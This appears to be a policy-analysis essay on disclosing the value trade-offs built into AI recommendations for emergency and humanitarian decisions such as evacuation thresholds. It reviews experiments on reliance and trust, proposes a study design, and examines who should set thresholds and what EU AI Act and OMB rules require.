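In the last case, staff caught the error before it was known to have caused any harm. GANNET SituationHub, a tool from the humanitarian organisation Data Friendly Space, uses language models to combine documents about a crisis into an overview for aid workers. After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, the tool took in government propaganda from media content. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* reports that the Myanmar Information Management Unit spotted the propaganda during a manual review and Data Friendly Space's staff removed it.

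The propaganda resembled ordinary crisis reporting in its language and layout, and the software could not distinguish the two. Reviewers who knew the country were able to recognise the propaganda, much as the pathologists could check the AI against the slide. A newly arrived aid worker reading the same overview would have been much less likely to notice it.

The account comes from the tool's own operator and supports the operator's case for human review. It doesn't cover how much propaganda reviewers missed in this or other crises. It is also unclear how close the mistake came to affecting aid. Mahanta and Johnson write that the propaganda entered the tool's output before anyone detected it, but that staff kept it out of the analysis that would inform the response.

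The propaganda was a factual problem, but choosing how strictly to check sources means trading speed against accuracy. Aid workers need an overview within hours of an earthquake, and checking every document would delay it. Mahanta and Johnson recommend light review for background information and closer review for anything that directly affects who receives aid. Someone must decide which category each output belongs to, and a background paragraph that describes a district as calm could still lead aid workers to send the lorries elsewhere.

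They describe a clearer value judgement in the tool's reports on the Palestinian territories. GANNET repeatedly combined information from Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza. Suppose 80% of people in one area urgently need food, compared with 20% in another with the same population. The combined figure would be 50%, and a donor who relied on it might divide the food equally, even if every figure behind the average was correct. The team fixed the problem by making the tool report separately on each governorate, a smaller administrative area.

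The team also prevents the tool from naming particular organisations in some places, because naming them could endanger staff or lead the authorities to block aid. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that this sacrifices accuracy for safety and access. Someone who reads only the overview can't tell whether an organisation is missing because it did nothing or because the tool left its name out. The team could disclose the rule in one line at the top of the report without revealing whom it covers.

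## Does stating the values change decisions?

An aid worker might read a line at the top of a report saying that the software leaves out some organisations' names, and do nothing differently. People might also ignore a threshold shown on an evacuation screen. No published experiment appears to have given emergency managers, dispatchers or medics the same recommendation with and without its value trade-offs and compared what they did. The triage pilot with 263 civilians varied whether people saw an explanation, not whether they saw the system's values. The nearest evidence comes from essay writing, science communication and criminal justice.

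### A chart of the AI's values

The closest study is *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), which varied whether people saw an AI's values and then measured their behaviour. The 149 participants, from India and the US, each wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, while a language model offered to finish their sentences. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as the importance of family, work and religion. One group saw those answers beside their own.

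The AI wrote 36% of the final text for people who saw no chart and 24% for people who saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values. Reliance averaged about a fifth lower across the three groups with a chart, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group that saw the chart first. That group also answered the values survey after writing, while the comparison group answered it before. Another group took the survey first and then saw the chart, so only the chart set it apart from the comparison group, and its reliance was not significantly lower. The main test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which overstates the evidence.

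Gao and colleagues expected the side-by-side comparison to reduce reliance further, but it didn't. Printing the official's threshold next to the system's may therefore not be enough to make officials rely on the system less.

The chart probably made participants more cautious about the AI's advice in general. Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so participants had few value conflicts to spot. Among people who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, but they may have differed in other ways too. General caution is a poor result for an evacuation. An official who would evacuate only at a risk of 25% or more should overrule a system that recommends evacuating at 10% when the forecast is 15%, but gains nothing by becoming warier of a system that also uses 25%.

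Stating agreeable values may not attract people to an adviser either. When two advisers in Park and colleagues' study recommended the same option, participants were not significantly more likely to choose the one whose reasons fitted their values (p = .54). However, they were only choosing whom to ask and never had to make the decision itself.

### Scientists who state their values

There is more evidence on what people think of an adviser who discloses values. Elliott, who argues for openness about value judgements in science, helped to test the objection that openness reduces credibility. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments, each with almost 500 Americans. Participants saw a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. Spence put economic growth first on some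 slides, put public health first on others, and stated no values on the rest. In the first experiment, Spence concluded either that the chemical causes harm or that it doesn't. In the second, Spence recommended either stricter or looser regulation.

The table shows how much stating a value changed trust in Spence, on a seven-point scale.

| Value stated | With a scientific conclusion | With a policy recommendation |
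|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |

No subgroup trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value, even one they shared. In the first experiment, people who favoured public health lost trust in Spence when Spence also favoured it and then found that the chemical was harmful, perhaps because the conclusion looked too convenient.

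The second experiment is the better guide to evacuation advice, which also proposes an action. In that experiment, stating a concern for public health lowered Spence's score only a little, while stating a concern for the economy lowered it by a full point. A software company could conclude that it should advertise its concern for lives and not mention that it also counts lost income, but the official needs to know about both.

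*Values disclosures and trust in science* (Hicks and Lobato, 2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 Americans and did not find the penalty for stating a value. The trustworthiness of the scientist, Spence, averaged 4.94 out of 7 with a stated value and 5.05 without one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .14). Sharing Spence's values made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for which value Spence had stated. Participants tended to rate Spence about 0.6 points higher when Spence put public health first, whether or not they shared that priority.

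That preference suggests that the average combines two opposite effects. If the two kinds of disclosure average 4.94 and differ by 0.6, their ratings are roughly 5.2 and 4.6, one above and one below the rating for no disclosure. What was disclosed would then matter more than whether anything was. The scientist's conclusion mattered even more, since Spence was rated a full point higher for finding harm than for not finding it.

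The two studies' results on the penalty differ even when Hicks and Lobato apply their own method to the original data. They suggest that the pandemic, which came between the experiments, may have made it routine for scientists to talk about protecting public health. Their sample also had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and they expect different results on polarised subjects such as climate change.

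Participants in both studies rated an unfamiliar scientist's character after reading one slide, and neither study asked them to act. Hicks and Lobato say it would be better to measure whether people accept the scientist's claims. A manager could think less of a software company after reading its weights and still make better decisions with its product.

In a later study, *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (Yang, Arpan and colleagues, 2025), a medical scientist told American adults about the values that motivated a project to develop AI for diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent tended to identify with the scientist more, and those who identified more held beliefs closer to the story's. But a manager can't learn where a system's threshold lies from its developer's good intentions, and a sympathetic story could win trust for a system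 with the wrong threshold.

### Trade-offs that people can adjust

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, let people change the trade-offs, which is close to the fullest of the four levels of disclosure. They built a family of models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. One control moved the decision threshold to trade off defendants wrongly flagged as dangerous against missed reoffenders. Another traded off total errors against the difference in errors between groups. At one threshold, cutting that difference between Black and White defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

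The display improved understanding. Crowd workers who never saw it answered 37% of the questions about trade-offs correctly, while those who used a graphical version got 56% right and those who used a plain-text version got 66%. But the groups rated their own understanding about equally, so people who hadn't understood the trade-off didn't realize it.

Of those who used the display, 47.4% changed their trust in the predictions, with 22.3% trusting them more and 25.1% less. In the comparison group, 30% changed their trust after only answering the questions, so the display accounts for perhaps 17 of the 47 percentage points. Some users trusted the predictions more because they now understood the model, while one trusted them less after seeing that the settings could produce "almost any type of results desired by researchers".

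Changes in trust in both directions could be a good sign. If disclosure works, people should trust a system less when they discover that it doesn't match their values, and more when they discover that it does. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the changes followed this pattern, and nobody in the experiment had to decide about a defendant. Despite the paper's title, no designers took part. The other participants were six experts on criminal justice, one of whom said the display could make a trade-off clear but couldn't settle the moral question.

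Participants' preferred settings varied widely. On the fairness control, 22% chose the smallest possible gap between groups, 17% chose the fewest total errors, and the rest chose settings in between. It is also easy to confuse which type of error a setting reduces. Yu and colleagues define fewer false negatives as releasing fewer people who will reoffend, but later describe participants who chose this as willing to release such people. An evacuation screen should use "missed floods" and "unneeded evacuations" instead of terms like "false negatives".

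Emergency planning has its own tradition of using explicit weights. Decision analysts such as French, Geldermann and Bertsch have used multi-criteria analysis, which adds up weighted scores as in the choice between the two flood-protection plans, in exercises about nuclear accidents. For example, sheltering indoors might score highest if radiation and disruption count equally, but relocation might score highest if radiation counts for more.

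Officials who work through such a calculation might change their choice, or they might keep it and become better at explaining it. Organisers can tell which happened only if they record each person's choice before showing the weights. They also need a second group that discusses the accident for just as long without weights, because a long discussion alone can change minds. Better explanations have some value, since residents may ask for them, but they don't show that stating the weights changed the decision.

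### Would a value statement mislead as explanations do?

The strongest evidence against disclosure comes from research on explanations, which give the reasons for a recommendation but need not state its values. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students in China each worked through 15 cases. For each patient, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw a language model's advice, and could then revise. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on a similar test without help. Some students also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning with each recommendation.

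Khanna, Wang and colleagues' undated draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports that these explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. In the 2025 version, the gain is 6.3 points and the loss is 4.9. Because the advice was usually right, explanations improved accuracy overall in both versions, by about 1.9 points on the draft's figures and about 3.3 on the 2025 figures. The draft reports a net gain of 3.2 points, apparently because it did not subtract the harm from wrong advice.

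A language model bases its explanation on what it has noticed about the patient, whether or not its conclusion is true, so it can defend a wrong drug as fluently as a right one. Khanna and colleagues represent the effect on the reader as a weight,

exp(λ × q)

where q is the quality of the explanation and λ is how strongly readers respond to quality. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 and good prose has no effect. If λ is positive, good prose makes right and wrong advice more convincing alike. Students with explanations revised their beliefs as if the AI were right 88% of the time in cases where it was right, and 79% of the time in cases where it was wrong. Both figures are above the true 73%.

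Displaying the AI's uncertainty didn't stop explanations of wrong advice from hurting students' performance. The explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points when the screen gave probabilities for two drugs and by 3.1 points when it named only one.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had driven its answer. These explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with giving up right answers more often. No comparable effects appeared when the AI was right. The indirect harm is less certain than the direct benefit, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not assign how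 competent or responsible people thought the AI was.

Value statements are easier for readers to judge than these explanations. A student who doesn't know whether a patient needs a particular drug can't use a fluent explanation to check. But an official who reads that the advice leaves out income lost over the next two years can judge whether to include it without knowing whether the flood will come. Even if the wording is persuasive, the official has an independent basis for rejecting the assumption.

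That advantage covers only part of a typical statement. "Loss avoided: $600 million for 54 deaths" combines a price per death with a forecast of deaths, and the official can judge only the price. Forecasts of this kind may be especially persuasive. In the pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 70.9% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they also saw its predicted outcomes, compared with 62.0% when they saw no explanation and 62.5% when they saw which features were behind the advice. Individual results varied a lot, so the difference may not hold up, but it is a reason to show predicted deaths separately from value weights on the screen.

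An honest value statement could also lead an official to trust the forecast too much. The London students who estimated risks of death gave an accurate adviser less weight when a less accurate one shared their values. An official who learns that the software shares the county's priorities might likewise stop checking its storm-surge figures. The statement would then improve the official's judgment about values but make their judgment about the facts worse.

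Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident would achieve 70% of the possible benefit, compared with 52% for always showing them. This rule wouldn't work for value assumptions. Evacuation software that followed it would display its value assumptions when the chance of a flood was close to 0% or 100%, where every reasonable threshold gives the same advice, but hide them at 15%, where the official needs them.

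### Scoring a choice without a right answer

Researchers could mark the medical students' answers right or wrong because each case had one correct drug. An evacuation decision has no single correct answer, so the usual reliance scores don't work for it.

Counting right and wrong decisions can mislead even when there is a right answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) score each decision by its payoff and compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In one experiment they reanalysed, which used questions from a law-school admission test, people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their payoff very little. Most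 of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

Value disclosure should mainly reduce discrimination loss, which can fall without changing the overall rate of reliance. Suppose an official receives ten recommendations, four of which conflict with the official's values. Without disclosure, the official follows five of the six acceptable ones and three of the four conflicting ones. With disclosure, the official follows all six acceptable ones and two of the conflicting ones. The total is eight out of ten both times, so a study that measured only overall reliance would show no effect.

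The method that Guo and colleagues use still needs to know what really happened in each case. For an evacuation, the official's own threshold can supply the standard before anyone knows whether the flood will come. Call that threshold t, and let p and L be the probability of a flood and the avoidable loss, as in the cost-loss rule. Leaving then costs t × L, and waiting has an expected loss of p × L. An official who chooses the worse of the two therefore loses, on average,

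L × |p − t|

and an official who chooses the better one loses nothing.

The table applies this to the official whose threshold is 25% and who follows the short-term system, whose threshold is 10%. L is $600 million, as before.

| Forecast | System's advice | Official's own threshold implies | Expected loss from following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | Wait | $0 |
| 15% | Leave | Wait | $60 million |
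| 24% | Leave | Wait | $6 million |
| 40% | Leave | Leave | $0 |

The mistake at 15% scores as ten times worse than the one at 24%, where the official is nearly indifferent. A second official with a 10% threshold would lose nothing by following the same advice in all four rows. Judged in hindsight, leaving at 15% would count as correct for both officials if the flood came and wrong for both if it didn't.

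The score also requires the official's own estimate of the probability. Suppose the screen shows 15%, but a phone call from the riverbank convinces the official that the chance is 30%. Leaving is then consistent with a 25% threshold, and if it was a mistake, the official misjudged the river. Researchers who record both probabilities can tell a factual error from a failure to apply one's own values.

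Measuring the threshold is the hardest step, and researchers can't simply infer it from choices. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no fixed rule linking their probability estimates to their yes-or-no answers. A general questionnaire isn't enough either. Park and colleagues used one to work out which option each person's values favoured, but acknowledge that the same value can motivate different actions.

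Researchers would do better to ask each official about a range of storms, describing outcomes sometimes as lives saved and sometimes as lives lost, because emergency managers' answers depend on that wording. If an official's answers place the threshold between 20% and 30%, researchers can score a choice made at 15% but should leave out one made at 24%.

Disclosing the system's values may change officials' own thresholds. An official might give a threshold of 25% in spring, read that the system uses 10%, and then give 12%. The official may have realised that injuries should count, or may simply have moved towards the system's number. To find out which, researchers could show other officials a system with a threshold of 40%. If their answers rise towards 40%, and they can't say which consideration changed their minds, the number is probably influencing them more than the reasons behind it.

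In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) offer another test for cases with no known answer, one that examines the recommendation rather than the person. They ask a language model the same question several times, reword it without changing the decision, add details, and then move it to related situations. Advice gets the lowest of four grades if it changes on repetition or rewording, and the highest if it passes every test. Independent people also tended to agree more with higher-graded advice. This was true for all seven models tested, and the result was significant for six.

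However, this test would not detect a poor match between the software's values and the official's. Software with a fixed 10% threshold gives the same answer every time, but the official with a 25% threshold should still overrule it at 15%. Agreement is also a weaker check when people disagree about values, because a minority may fully understand the choice and weigh it differently.

### The missing experiment

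To test this directly, researchers would recruit people who make these decisions professionally, such as county emergency managers. Several weeks before the test, they would give them a short course in probability, so that difficulty with percentages didn't obscure the effect of values. They would then measure each person's threshold with two separate sets of storms, using one to set up the matched system and the other to score the official's choices. Using the same answers for both would give the matched system an unfair advantage, because any errors in those answers would affect its settings and the scoring in the same way.

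Each official would then handle a series of simulated storms while phone calls and road closures competed for attention. Four features would vary independently.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Forecast quality | Accurate, or poor with river-gauge readings on a second screen that contradict it |
| Value match | System's threshold equal to the official's, well below it, or well above it |
| Disclosure | None, the goal only, the threshold with the itemised costs and the point where the advice changes, or an equally long explanation of the forecast |
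| Time | Two minutes or ten minutes |

Some of the mismatched thresholds must be higher than the official's own and some lower. If they were all too low, an official who just became reluctant to evacuate would seem to be using the disclosure well. The explanation of the forecast controls for the possibility that any extra text makes people more cautious, as the chart of values may have done for the essay writers. Another group would see the forecast and a table of options with no recommendation, as SAPEA proposes for hard choices.

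Researchers should write down in advance which results would count for and against each view.

| View | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| State the values | Officials overrule mismatched advice more often and follow matched advice as often as before | They follow both kinds less often, or disclosure changes nothing |
| Match the values | The matched system without disclosure gives smaller losses than the mismatched system with it, even with poor forecasts | Officials stop checking the matched system's poor forecasts and lose more from this than they gain from the match |
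| Leave the choice to people | Officials with only the table choose closer to their own thresholds than officials with a recommendation | They depart further from their thresholds, or run out of time |

In the last comparison, a table will probably do better than a recommendation from a badly matched system and may do worse than one from a well-matched system, so researchers should report the two results separately. They should also check how often each group noticed the contradictory gauge readings, because a table might help officials think about values without helping them spot a poor forecast.

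The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose officials follow 80% of mismatched recommendations without disclosure, and researchers want to detect a fall to 65% with it. If each official made one decision, researchers would need about 138 officials in each of the two groups, or 276 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The Chinese experiment on AI advice recruited 322 emergency officials. Showing that disclosure affects reliance on mismatched advice more than on matched advice would take more data, which researchers could collect by having each official handle several storms.

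Varying how long duty officers have to decide could show which view is right. If disclosure reduces losses when they have ten minutes but not when they have two, a county would do better to examine the system's values before hurricane season than to rely on a duty officer to read them during the emergency. If disclosure doesn't reduce losses even with ten minutes, putting the values on the screen is not enough, and the case for matching them in advance or removing the recommendation becomes stronger.

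## Who should set the values, and who answers for the result

An experiment could show whether officials overrule software built on values they don't share, but not whose values it should be built on. In the hurricane example, somebody has to set the threshold at 10% or 25%, and at a forecast of 15% that choice determines whether the county evacuates. The candidates are the official on duty, the agency, elected politicians, the residents, and the company that sold the software.

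### Five candidates

The official on duty may know something that nobody could have written into the software, such as that the bridge out of town has just flooded. But if each official applies a personal threshold, residents' protection depends on who is on shift. The official on duty also has less time than anyone else to think about how much weight to give a lost week's income.

An agency can set the values before an emergency, consult doctors and lawyers, and then treat every resident alike. But agencies have their own priorities. Planners and emergency managers wanted different things from flood protection, so a county partly determines the values when it chooses which department will set them.

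Elected politicians have the mandate that SAPEA says AI lacks. County commissioners can hear objections before they vote on a threshold, and voters can remove them afterwards. But politicians who fear losing the next election may choose the threshold that protects them from blame over the one that best protects the county.

Residents bear the consequences, and they know best what they lose by spending a night in a shelter. Their losses differ, though. An office worker with a car and savings can leave easily, while someone on hourly pay may lose a week's wages. If the county simply takes a vote, the majority can set an evacuation threshold that suits people with cars.

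The company usually sets the threshold by default, because nobody else has specified a number. Its best claim to that role is that it may have seen how different thresholds worked out in dozens of counties. But it has no mandate and doesn't live with the result. It may also prefer a low threshold, because a missed flood would hurt its reputation more than an unneeded evacuation.

The five have different strengths, so they can share the work. The commissioners could choose the threshold at a public meeting, after the company has shown what each option would have meant in past storms and residents have responded. The agency would set up and test the software. The duty officer could depart from the threshold, but would have to record a reason. This also makes it easier to tell who should answer when something goes wrong.

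| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Floods followed one in five of the forecasts that showed 5% | The company or weather service that made the forecasts |
| The county chose 25%, but the software recommended leaving at 18% | The company, and the agency that failed to test it |
| The forecast showed 40%, and the duty officer waited | The duty officer |
| The forecast showed 15%, everyone followed the 25% threshold, and people drowned | The commissioners who chose 25% |

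In the last row, the commissioners may have a good defence, because a 25% threshold means accepting some floods. But they have to make that defence themselves and can't say that the computer decided.

### How blame moves the threshold

Officials already adjust their evacuation thresholds to the people they answer to. In *Trade-offs in a Tempest*, Eggers, Shapira and Dye (2014) modelled how local officials decide on hurricane evacuations. According to NYU Stern's *A Category 5 Decision*, they used data on eight storms that hit Florida in 2004 and 2005 and on the decisions of 67 counties. In their model, an official sets the threshold by comparing the expected losses from two errors: ordering an evacuation when the storm misses, and not ordering one when it hits. Each error hurts some groups more than others, and officials give more weight to groups whose support they need.

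A small addition to the cost-loss rule shows how this works. Let F be the blame the official expects for an unnecessary evacuation and M the blame for failing to order a necessary one, both in dollars that the official would consider equally bad. Evacuating costs C, plus F if no flood comes. Waiting costs L + M if the flood comes. The official therefore evacuates when

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F + M).

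With the short-term company's figures, C is $60 million and L is $600 million, so an official who expects no blame has a threshold of 10%. The threshold rises to 18% if the official dreads complaints about a needless evacuation as much as a loss of $60 million, and falls to 5% if the official dreads an inquiry into drowned residents as much as a loss of $600 million. At a forecast of 15%, the official who fears complaints waits and the one who fears an inquiry orders an evacuation, although the county's costs are the same in both cases.

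Eggers, Shapira and Dye also suggest that smaller counties may copy other counties' decisions to deflect blame. Suppose a large neighbour orders an evacuation, and this reduces the smaller county's expected blame for a needless evacuation from $60 million to $10 million. Its threshold for evacuating drops from 18% to about 11%, so it now evacuates at 15%, even if the neighbour knew nothing new about the storm.

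Following software can protect an official from blame in the same way. The official who counts lasting income losses has a threshold of 25%. If the screen shows "Leave" and the official waits, an inquiry will ask why. If the official dreads that questioning as much as a loss of $600 million, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and the official follows advice that conflicts with the county's values. Stating the software's threshold on the screen would not fix this, because the official already knows the advice is wrong for the county. A threshold that the commissioners had adopted in public would help more, because the official could cite it at the inquiry.

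The Florida study's main results are five propositions about when officials will make decisions that are bad for the community as a whole. They are plausible explanations rather than measured effects, and the study predates current AI tools. As remedies, it suggests a more transparent process and an official committee that includes several stakeholder groups. A committee would protect a single official from pressure, but it could leave nobody clearly responsible unless it published its threshold and votes.

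### What makes an allocation acceptable

Residents might accept an unwelcome decision if they trust whoever made it. In *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) tested this on 1,602 Germans in spring 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Each participant read that either an algorithm or Germany's vaccination commission had prioritized either teachers or prisoners, both groups at high risk of infection, for vaccination. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much they accepted and agreed with the decision.

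Putting prisoners first lowered the rating by 0.66 points, from 3.34 to 2.68. Ratings were almost the same whether the commission or the algorithm had decided. When teachers came first, the estimated ratings were 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the algorithm. People who trusted the decision-maker objected to putting prisoners first about as much as people who didn't.

An agency therefore can't rely on its reputation, or on a machine's apparent neutrality, to get people to accept unpopular value weights. But the study measured whether people accepted a decision, not whether the decision was right or who had the authority to make it. Putting prisoners first, for example, may be justified even if most people dislike it, because prisoners can't easily keep their distance from each other. The result is a reason to consult the public without letting a majority set the weights alone.

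Participants received no explanation of the decisions. Lünich and Kieslich suggest testing whether an explanation would reduce the objections. This would also be a good test of value transparency for the public. One group could read only that prisoners come first, and another could also read that the plan gives priority to whoever is most likely to catch the virus.

Their paper also describes how careless programming can introduce a value judgement. In early 2021, the German state of Bavaria used software to assign vaccination appointments to people aged 80 or over and to younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. The software gave priority to people with higher scores. Each person's score was their age, except that everyone under 80 received a random number between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old scored 80, so a 30-year-old nurse had about a 95% chance of ranking higher. Few 80-year-olds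 got appointments, and staff had to contact them by hand. The rule looked harmless until people saw who came first, as did a formula at a Stanford hospital that passed over most frontline doctors. A trial run with 20 invented patients would probably have revealed the problem.

### Fixing the values before the emergency

Emergency managers in Lee County, in south-west Florida, have tried to define and document their evacuation decisions in advance. Fournier's *Evacuation decision-making* describes a model that takes account of decision-makers' preferences about risk. Many of the county's people live in vulnerable areas with few roads out and little shelter nearby, so an evacuation takes an extremely long time.

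Long evacuations make it harder to choose a threshold. Suppose clearing a county takes 36 hours, and forecasts made 36 hours ahead almost never show more than a 20% chance of a deadly flood. A county with a 25% threshold would then almost never order an evacuation in time. The commissioners might accept that, lower the threshold, or pay for another road, but they need to discover the problem before a storm approaches.

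Humanitarian agencies have a more formal method, called anticipatory action. A funder and an agency agree in advance on a trigger, a forecast that releases money for a fixed plan before the disaster strikes. Suppose the plan gives $100 each to 20,000 households along a river, so each release costs $2 million. The funder and the agency check three possible triggers against past forecasts from a 20-year period that had five severe floods.

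| Trigger: forecast chance of a severe flood | Releases in 20 years | Severe floods reached in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Lowering the trigger from 50% to 30% gets money to the households before one more flood, but it also causes two more false alarms. The partners must decide whether helping before that flood is worth the $4 million paid out in the false alarms, or $200 for each household reached. The money isn't entirely wasted, because poor families still receive it, but it may not be available for the next flood.

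The advantage of this method is that people argue about the table when no flood threatens. Once the forecast passes the trigger, the money goes out and no official has to risk blame for a false alarm. If the funder chose 50%, it has already agreed to pay for about two false alarms every 20 years.

A fixed trigger can also fail. Five floods are too few to estimate its success rate reliably, since one more missed flood would change the rate considerably. The forecast may also leave out a danger such as a broken dam upstream. The partners therefore need a rule for who may release the money without the trigger, and on what evidence. A county could use the same method for evacuations by replaying past storms at thresholds of 10% and 25% and publishing the results.

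### Values that arrive in an update

An agency can only agree on a trade-off that it knows about. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital-rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews with people in and around the humanitarian sector. It finds that AI often enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already use, without a formal decision to adopt it. Users sometimes don't know that the feature they are using relies on an algorithm.

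Suppose a county buys mapping software that displays rescue requests in the order they arrive, and a later update sorts them by "urgency" instead. To do this, the software must rank, say, a person with chest pain against a child on a roof, but nobody at the county chose that ranking. If the new list looks like the old one, dispatchers may not notice that the order is now a recommendation about whom to help first.

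Coppi argues that buying software mainly on price can't protect organisations from products that keep changing. Aid organisations should assume that any outside software may contain algorithms, especially if they can't audit it. The interviews don't show how often an update has changed who receives help, and a county emergency office may buy software differently from an aid organisation.

Even so, the remedy is inexpensive. A county can require its supplier to announce any change to a ranking, threshold or weight. It can also keep a file of 50 invented storms and rescue requests and run these cases through the software after every update. If the advice for a storm with a 15% chance of flooding changes from "wait" to "leave", the county should find out why before putting the software back into use.

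### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Annex III* list includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, prioritize dispatch, or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk.

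| What the system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker judge severity | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Prepares weather-risk information for placing crews, which analysts and a commander then evaluate | On the list, but exempt |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | On the list, but exempt |
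| Predicts floods or the spread of fires in general | Not on the list |

Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't by itself exempt a system from being classed as high-risk. The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen and the ambulance ranking in Sweden both resemble the examples of high-risk systems.

Evacuation advice is harder to classify. The guidelines say that organisations that carry out evacuations can count as emergency services, so software that decides where to send rescue buses probably qualifies. Software that only recommends telling residents to leave may not, because it dispatches nobody. None of the guidelines' examples covers this second kind, although its threshold for recommending evacuation could affect more people than any ambulance ranking.

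The exemption for factual displays also assumes that facts and priorities are easy to separate, but even a damage map can determine whom crews reach first.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them clear instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret its output. The Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest goal. The clause also covers only over-reliance, whereas the dispatchers in Copenhagen missed some cardiac arrests despite correct alerts.

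None of these provisions expressly requires a provider to tell users which value trade-offs a recommendation assumes. The nearest one, in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, requires the technical file that providers prepare for regulators to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and key design choices with the reasons for them. The 4:2:1:1 weights in the Swedish software would probably belong in that file, but the dispatcher doesn't receive it. The annex also mentions "trade-offs", but the term refers to technical choices made to comply with the Act, such as giving up some accuracy to make a system easier to interpret, and not to weighing lives against disruption.

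A county could argue that officials can't interpret "Leave" correctly without knowing the threshold, so the instructions must include it. That reading is reasonable but untested, and the duties don't apply yet. The gap also matters for blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter if a system causes harm. An official could follow them perfectly and still apply a threshold that the county would have rejected.

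*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. An agency could use that assessment to record its value weights and who approved them.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to emergency systems in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Systems already in use before the December 2027 date generally escape the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A dispatch centre that installs software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more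 than two and a half years before the duties apply. The amendment also softened organisations' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

### What US federal rules require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. It has issued memos under the Biden and Trump administrations that require agencies to manage risks before they use AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memos from both administrations to the same decade of advocacy.

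Under OMB's 2025 memo M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety, with or without human oversight. AI used for the safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, expected benefits, data and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train operators and, where appropriate, take feedback from the public. Its chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some cases but must generally publish a summary of the reasons.

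The official who signs answers for the decision to use the system. But the signature covers the risks of using AI, and the required assessment has no entry for thresholds or value weights. Like the EU rules, the memo doesn't expressly require anyone to disclose value trade-offs. An official could sign for the short-term company's evacuation software without learning that it leaves out lasting income losses.

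The memo deals with updates more directly, requiring agencies to reassess a system after a "significant modification". It defines this as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Lowering an evacuation threshold from 25% to 10% seems to qualify. Agencies that can't see a supplier's code must test the system in other ways, such as sending it queries and observing its answers, which could reveal an evacuation threshold.

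However, the memo's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. A simple program that recommends leaving whenever an official enters a probability above 10% might therefore not count as AI, even though the 10% threshold is clearly a value judgement.

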